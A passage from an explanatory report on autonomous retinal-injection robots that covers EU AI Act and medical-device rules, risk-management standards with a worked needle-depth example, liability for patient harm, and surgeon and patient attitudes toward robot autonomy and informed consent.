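| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 14, begin for medical devices |

Manufacturers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

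If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but it is unclear whether that includes every public hospital. A retinal robot's software would probably change often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on which updates count as significant. Retraining the network that finds the retinal layers should count, because it could change where the needle stops.

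Official guidance on combining the two laws came out in June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities, wrote it with the AI Board (AIB), which represents member states on AI policy. The AIB's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* states that its answers are not legally binding. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, a manufacturer can use one quality system, one technical file and one assessment for both laws, provided they cover all the requirements of each. For a retinal robot, the same file could hold the risk analysis of needle depth and the evidence that surgeons can oversee the injection. The guidance predates the new timetable, so companies should take their dates from the 2026 regulation.

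Article 14 may also change before it takes effect. The Commission can limit it for devices that already have equivalent or better protection under the MDR. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has no specific rule on over-reliance or on stopping an AI system. Dropping Article 14 for an autonomous needle would therefore be hard to justify.

Lawmakers disagree about how far to merge the two laws. In the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping parallel duties, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Parliament had wanted to put the AI requirements into the device rules.

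The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the MDR reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to medical devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament is expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow.

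The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Testing organisations earn money from these checks, and manufacturers save money by avoiding them. The association still has a point about surgery, because the nuisance of duplicate paperwork is minor compared with the risk that a patient could lose their sight if the stop function isn't tested.

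### What the standards add

Laws set requirements, and technical standards describe accepted ways to meet them. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards, but EU law presumes that a device meets a legal requirement if it complies with a standard that the Commission has listed for that purpose.

| Standard | Main demand | Example for a retinal injection |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77, robotically assisted surgical equipment | Prevent hazardous unintended movement, and keep the robot safe after a single fault | The needle stops if a position sensor fails |
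| IEC TR 60601-4-1, degrees of autonomy | Describe who generates, selects, executes and monitors each action | Software proposes a path, the surgeon selects it, the robot follows it and both monitor |
| ISO 14971, risk management | Identify hazards, then estimate, reduce and recheck the risks | The needle goes too deep |
| IEC 62366-1, usability | Find dangerous user errors and test the design with representative users | A surgeon mistakes a frozen image for a live one |
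| IEC 60601-1-10, closed-loop control | Specify how the controller responds to changes and lost measurements | The robot switches to a predictable fallback when scans stop |

IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. Its four functions are useful for finding gaps in a supervision plan. If a manufacturer assigns monitoring to the surgeon, the next step is to check what the surgeon can see and how quickly.

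The closed-loop standard fits retinal surgery imperfectly because it was written for machines that control a bodily quantity, such as blood pressure or blood sugar. It would clearly cover a robot that regulates the pressure inside the eye, but it may not cover one that controls the depth of a needle. Its approach is still worth applying to needle controllers, because they can also overshoot their target or act on a bad measurement.

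### A needle that goes too deep

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It distinguishes the hazard from the hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard, and from the harm itself. The following example uses a hypothetical robot and illustrative probabilities.

The robot aims for a point 90% of the way through the retina. In a retina 271 micrometres thick, that leaves 27 micrometres above the pigment epithelium. Suppose the needle's shadow hides this layer and the software draws it 50 micrometres too deep. The robot then aims for

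0.9 × (271 + 50) ≈ 289 micrometres

and the tip goes 18 micrometres past the surface of the pigment epithelium.

| Step | Entry in the risk file |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A sharp needle moving close to the pigment epithelium |
| Hazardous situation | The layer is drawn too deep and the tip reaches it, in 2% of injections |
| Harm | Permanent loss of vision, in half of those cases |
| Initial risk | Severe harm in 2% × 50% = 1% of injections |
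| Manufacturer's limit | 0.1% |
| Safeguard | Automatic stop when the retina appears to thicken |
| Remaining risk | 0.05%, if the stop prevents 95% of these injuries |

Under both ISO 14971 and the MDR, the manufacturer should reduce risk first by making the design safer, then by adding protective measures, and last through warnings and training. A safer design might aim for a shallower point, but fluid released there could split the retina's layers instead of collecting beneath them. The manufacturer therefore needs a protective measure as well.

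One option is to measure the retina's thickness at the injection site just before insertion, when the needle casts no shadow there. A needle pressing on the retina should compress it, so if the retina seems to thicken during insertion, the software has probably misplaced a layer. An error of *e* micrometres takes the tip 0.9 × *e* too deep, so the robot has to stop at an apparent thickening of no more than

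27 / 0.9 = 30 micrometres

But ordinary measurement errors are almost as large, averaging 21 micrometres for the pigment epithelium in Arikan and colleagues' tests. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about one scan in eight would show a false thickening of more than 30 micrometres. The average error would have to fall to about 10 micrometres to bring this down to one scan in a hundred.

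To reduce false alarms, the robot could wait for three suspicious scans in a row before stopping. At Arikan and colleagues' scanning rate, this would delay the stop by 0.23 seconds. Even at a slow final speed of 0.06 millimetres per second, a needle at 45 degrees would go 10 micrometres deeper during the delay, which is over a third of the margin. The manufacturer would then have to lower the 30-micrometre threshold, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

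ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to check whether a safeguard creates new risks, such as false alarms that leave the needle in moving tissue. The MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer that met the 0.1% limit would therefore still have to reduce the risk further if a better sensor made that practical.

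To test the stop, engineers could shift the layer's position in the robot's software during insertions into removed eyes. The robot would pass a trial if the tip stopped above the pigment epithelium. It would have to pass 59 trials in a row to show with 95% confidence that the stop works at least 95% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for animal experiments. The engineers should check the final depth with a separate instrument, since the robot's own scan could have the same shadow. They should also include thin and diseased human donor retinas, because the software may fail differently there.

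A usability test would present surgeons in a simulator with real and false alarms and record whether they wait, withdraw the needle or override the stop. Principles for medical AI published in 2025 by regulators from the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Japan, through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, support this kind of testing. They recommend assessing the clinician and the AI as a team but do not set specific rules for autonomous surgery.

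## Who is responsible for harm, and what do surgeons and patients accept?

If a robot injures a patient's retina while following a plan that the surgeon approved, the patient could sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. If the surgeon had no time to prevent the injury, the claim against the surgeon is weaker and the claim against the manufacturer is usually stronger. Courts have not ruled on such a case, because no retinal robot that inserts a needle by itself is on sale.

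Surgeons generally expect to remain responsible for their patients, even when they use AI. Patients are fairly open to robots that handle instruments, but few would let a robot make decisions that could leave them disabled.

### A torn retina

Suppose a patient needs gene therapy injected under the retina. The surgeon picks a target on the OCT scan and approves the robot's plan. During the three-second insertion, the software misjudges the position of a layer hidden by the needle's shadow. The surgeon is watching but cannot react before the needle goes too deep. It tears the retina, and the patient permanently loses central vision.

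### Claims in the United States

The patient would sue the surgeon for malpractice, a form of negligence, and would have to show that the surgeon's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury. The standard is the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES. There is no settled standard for supervising a retinal robot, so expert witnesses would have to argue about what a competent supervisor does.

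It is easier to judge whether the surgeon should have approved the plan. If the scan clearly showed a blood vessel in the needle's path, blaming the software would probably not help the surgeon. US courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. Ignoring the software may not protect a surgeon either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public suggesting that if an AI advises departing from standard care and the patient does badly, doctors who reject the advice are no safer from blame than doctors who follow it.

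A hospital could be negligent if it bought a robot that was unsuitable for its patients, failed to install a safety update or let a surgeon use the robot without training. If the surgeon is an employee, the hospital may also have to pay for the surgeon's negligence.

The patient could argue that the manufacturer's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect has to show that a safer design, such as one with a slower needle or an automatic stop, was practical. Manufacturers usually have to warn the doctor, not the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 case about the da Vinci robot, Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot.

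An injured patient's ability to sue the manufacturer could depend on the robot's route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims that would impose requirements beyond the federal ones on a device with premarket approval. Patients can still bring some claims that the manufacturer violated the federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route. Putting highly autonomous robots in Class III, which usually requires premarket approval, could therefore leave injured patients with fewer claims.

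### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the patient's claim against the manufacturer would depend on national laws that implement *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for implementing it. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification can bring a product under the new ones.

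Some countries have left little time to write the revised EU Product Liability Directive into national law before the deadline. Only Hungary had adopted its law by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports. Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so patients in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law until the new rules pass.

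Under the directive, the patient must prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Regulatory approval counts as evidence of safety but does not rule out a defect.

Proving a defect inside a neural network could be very hard for a patient, so the directive makes it easier in several ways.

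| Patient's difficulty | What the directive provides | In the retinal case |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer holds the evidence | If the claim is plausible, a court can order disclosure; it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply | Robot logs, OCT images and test results |
| The technology is too complex | A court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, if proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that the point is likely | Why the network misplaced the layer |
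| Nobody can explain exactly what failed | A court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A needle that kept going after the robot reached its programmed depth |
| The robot broke a safety rule | A court presumes a defect if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of injury | From August 2028, possibly the AI Act's rules on human oversight |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Matheson notes that the directive gives innovative medical devices as an example of complexity that can justify easing the burden of proof, so a retinal robot would be a strong candidate for that easing. Germany's act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers, but a third party's refusal does not create a presumption that the robot was defective.

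The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the robot. That would be difficult to argue here, because researchers have published studies of how needle shadows mislead the software. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the fault came from a later software update that it controlled.

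The directive doesn't govern negligence claims against the surgeon or hospital. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still governs these claims. A hospital could still count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot, for example by retraining the network on its own patients' data without the company's involvement.

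Britain has not changed its law. Its Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### If the surgeon could not have intervened

A surgeon is not negligent for failing to do what no competent surgeon could have done. Even a surgeon who looked away may not be liable for the injury, because the patient usually has to show that proper attention would more likely than not have prevented it. If an alert surgeon could have saved the retina in only 3 out of 10 such cases, the patient would normally lose on this point, although some US states allow compensation for the lost chance of a better result.

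The surgeon's earlier decisions still count, as the table shows.

| Defendant | If the surgeon had time to stop the needle | If nobody could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | May be liable for missing a visible error or reacting late | Liable mainly for earlier mistakes, such as approving a bad plan or choosing an unsuitable patient |
| Hospital | May share liability for poor training or staffing | May be liable for buying or using a robot that its staff could not supervise safely |
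| US manufacturer | Can argue that the surgeon's mistake caused some or all of the harm | Has a weaker argument, especially if an automatic stop was practical |
| EU manufacturer | Owes the patient full compensation if a defect contributed | Owes the same, with less prospect of recovering money from the surgeon |

The last row follows from the directive's rule that a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. Suppose a court awards €1 million and attributes 20% of the blame to the surgeon. The patient could collect the whole sum from the manufacturer, which might then recover €200,000 from the surgeon or the surgeon's insurer if national law allows.

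Hashimoto and colleagues warn that companies supplying AI to hospitals may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses, which could leave a hospital paying for a failure in software it can't inspect. In the EU, such clauses cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the patient under the directive.

### Does the supervisor become a scapegoat?

People often blame whoever was closest to an accident, so the legal position may be less reassuring for surgeons than it looks. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human supervisor takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. A surgeon who approved the plan and sat beside the robot is likely to be blamed in this way, even if the needle moved too fast to stop.

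For example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The comparison with surgery is imperfect because prosecutors said the driver had been streaming a television show and could have avoided the crash by watching the road. A fully attentive surgeon would have a much better defence, but might still face a lawsuit, an investigation and a damaged reputation.

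Blaming the supervising surgeon is also bad for safety. If a hospital concludes that the surgeon should have reacted faster, it may order more training and leave the needle's speed unchanged. The next surgeon would then face the same impossible task.

Removing the surgeon's responsibility could leave patients worse off. Somebody has to decide whether a patient should have the operation, notice when the plan doesn't fit and explain what went wrong afterwards, and a manufacturer's engineer has never met the patient. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 2026 article in *Frontiers in Science*, argues for keeping surgeons as the main decision-makers. The AI would offer several options for the next step, each with its probability of success and a confidence interval, and the surgeon would select or change one and carry it out. The article argues that this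 would make liability clearer and preserve the chain of command in the operating room.

The argument is convincing for decisions the surgeon has time to consider, but much less so when a needle is already moving through the retina. The article also cites evidence that people and AI working together perform worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. Naming a supervisor makes it clear whom to ask for an explanation, but does not necessarily make the operation safer.

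A fairer rule would hold the surgeon responsible for choosing the patient, approving the plan and responding to problems that a person can realistically catch. The manufacturer would be responsible for what the robot does faster than anyone can react. Courts would need the robot's logs to divide responsibility this way. Meaningful human control, discussed earlier, requires a similar match between responsibility and the power to act.

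### What professional bodies recommend

Hashimoto and colleagues take a fairly traditional position on the surgeon's duty. They say surgeons remain the final decision-makers and cannot hand their judgement to an AI. But they also recognise that automation bias can defeat the oversight these systems depend on, and that an injury may result from failures by the developer, hospital and surgeon together. (Hashimoto is a consultant for Medtronic, which makes surgical robots.)

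The main proposal is that surgeons should be certified for each AI tool they use, based on its limits and known failures. Hospitals would set up committees to vet these tools and check their performance regularly. This would help with problems that a surgeon can learn to recognise, such as a poor scan, but not with a needle that moves too fast to stop.

In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a September 2025 working draft from SAGES, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues place autonomous and semi-autonomous surgical systems in the highest of three risk categories. They call for rigorous randomised trials, mandatory training and automatic shutdown triggers. They also warn that responsibility is unclear when one company makes the hardware and another makes the software.

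In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a personal viewpoint in the *Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons*, Jacobs (2026) says patients must know "who—or what" is operating and who is accountable. This is sound advice, but Jacobs also states that robotic surgery has reached Level 4. Lee and colleagues found no robot above Level 3 on the US market, and the autonomous gallbladder operations Jacobs mentions were performed on organs removed from pigs. Professional bodies need to distinguish experiments from available treatments if they want patients to understand the difference.

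### What surgeons say

Surgeons seem to expect to be blamed for harm. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Liability for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports on six online focus groups in which 11 surgeons from the EU and 7 from the United States discussed hypothetical cases of bowel surgery with AI. They saw benefits in the technology and accepted that surgeons would be responsible for its use, but doubted that manufacturers would be held liable. Eighteen surgeons are too few to represent the profession, and none of the cases involved a robot working under the retina.

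Their doubts about manufacturers may prove too pessimistic in the EU, where the new directive makes it easier to bring claims against companies. A surgeon who is willing to accept responsibility for harm may still be unable to prevent it.

The poll of European microsurgery centres described earlier, in which most favoured automation, covered only long-term goals. Agreeing that automation is valuable is much easier than agreeing to supervise a particular robot and answer for its mistakes.

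### What patients say

In the most relevant patient study, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery (*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*). The interviewers described robots in development that could perform some actions without a surgeon's direct control, and asked participants how willing they would be to have surgery with one.

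Overall, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing. Only 14% were that willing if the robot controlled decisions that could create a disability. If it controlled the instruments, 46% were that willing according to the abstract, or 43% according to the main text. The researchers counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so the remaining respondents would not necessarily refuse.

Nearly all participants wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation. Many were more comfortable with a robot removing an appendix than with one operating on the brain. One woman feared a computer glitch that would come "too late for the surgeon to correct", which is what happens in the torn-retina case.

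The sample was small, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the participants were typical of surgical patients. They may not have been, since most of the people the researchers contacted did not take part. Only one participant's most recent operation was on the eye, and everyone was judging a hypothetical robot. Someone losing their sight might accept more risk than someone imagining a routine operation, or might be more afraid of losing what sight remains.

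Respondents to a larger US survey were also more positive about surgeon-controlled and "semiautonomous" robots than about autonomous ones. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,221 responses collected online in October 2020.

The two US studies used "semi-autonomous" to mean different things. Shen and colleagues told people that a semi-autonomous robot guides the surgeon but takes no independent action. Under their definitions, a robot that inserts a retinal needle by itself would be closer to the autonomous category, which people liked least. The Vanderbilt researchers would call the same robot semi-autonomous. Anyone quoting public support for "semi-autonomous surgery" therefore needs to say what the robot would do.

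Shen and colleagues concluded that safety and reliability largely drove people's attitudes, but the answers to their questions on these subjects were inconsistent. On a scale where 0.7 or more indicates high consistency, the answers scored 0.22 for personal risk and 0.26 for reliability. A 2026 survey in the United Arab Emirates, *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, gives their conclusion some support. It found that belief in a robot's safety was the only independent predictor of preferring robotic surgery, although its questions were about today's robots.

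A 2017 European poll was much larger but less specific. Torrent-Sellens, Jiménez-Zarco and Saigí-Rubió (2021), in *Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?*, analysed 27,901 responses from all 28 countries then in the EU. Respondents said how they felt about a robot performing a medical operation on them. Some may have pictured a surgeon at a console and others a machine working alone.

### What informed consent should cover

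Many patients don't know what surgical robots do. In a 2016 survey cited by Shen and colleagues, 21% of 747 respondents thought that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously. If a surgeon says only that the operation is "robot-assisted", some patients will overestimate the robot's autonomy and others will underestimate it.

*How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023) discusses consent using the hypothetical case of a breast cancer patient considering AI-assisted robotic surgery. Hashimoto and colleagues say patients should understand how the work is divided between surgeon and machine, how the surgeon can override the system, and what training the surgeon has had. The table applies this advice to an automated retinal injection.

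| Topic | What the surgeon should explain |
|---|---|
| Who performs each step | The surgeon prepares the eye and approves the target, the robot inserts the needle, and the surgeon decides when to release the drug |
| Ability to stop | The surgeon can stop the robot above the retina, but may not be able to react in time once the needle is inside |
| Evidence for the robot | How many patients have had this procedure, whether they had the same disease, and how their results compared with other methods |
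| The surgeon's experience | Number of operations with this robot, serious complications, and how often the surgeon had to take over |
| Alternatives | Manual injection, a surgeon-controlled robot, waiting or no treatment |
| Recordings | What data the robot stores, who can see it and whether the company wants to reuse it |

The surgeon should explain the evidence in numbers that patients can understand. If none of the first 30 patients had a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the calculation used earlier for animal experiments. Telling patients that the robot has "a perfect safety record" would therefore be misleading. The surgeon also should not present results from pig eyes as if they came from people.

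Many of the Vanderbilt participants wanted reassurance that a surgeon would oversee the robot. A patient who agrees because "the surgeon will be watching" may reasonably assume that the surgeon can stop the robot in time to prevent an injury. If the surgeon can't do that during the insertion, the patient has consented in the belief that the operation is safer than it is.

A surgeon who leaves out important information can face a separate legal claim, even if they operated competently. In the United States, the patient generally has to show that proper disclosure would have led to a different decision and that the undisclosed risk caused harm. States differ on whether to judge disclosure by what doctors normally say or by what a reasonable patient would want to know. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that failing to disclose a lack of certification for an AI tool could also breach informed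 consent.

Signing a consent form means that the patient accepted the known risks of a properly performed operation. It does not excuse negligence or a defective robot.

Permission to reuse data should be separate from consent to treatment. The *Frontiers in Science* article recommends letting patients accept AI-assisted treatment while refusing the use of their data to train software or develop products. It also suggests letting them change their minds about data use later. Patients can't change their minds about the injection once it has been given, so the surgeon should discuss the robot well before the day of the operation, when they still have time to ask for another method.
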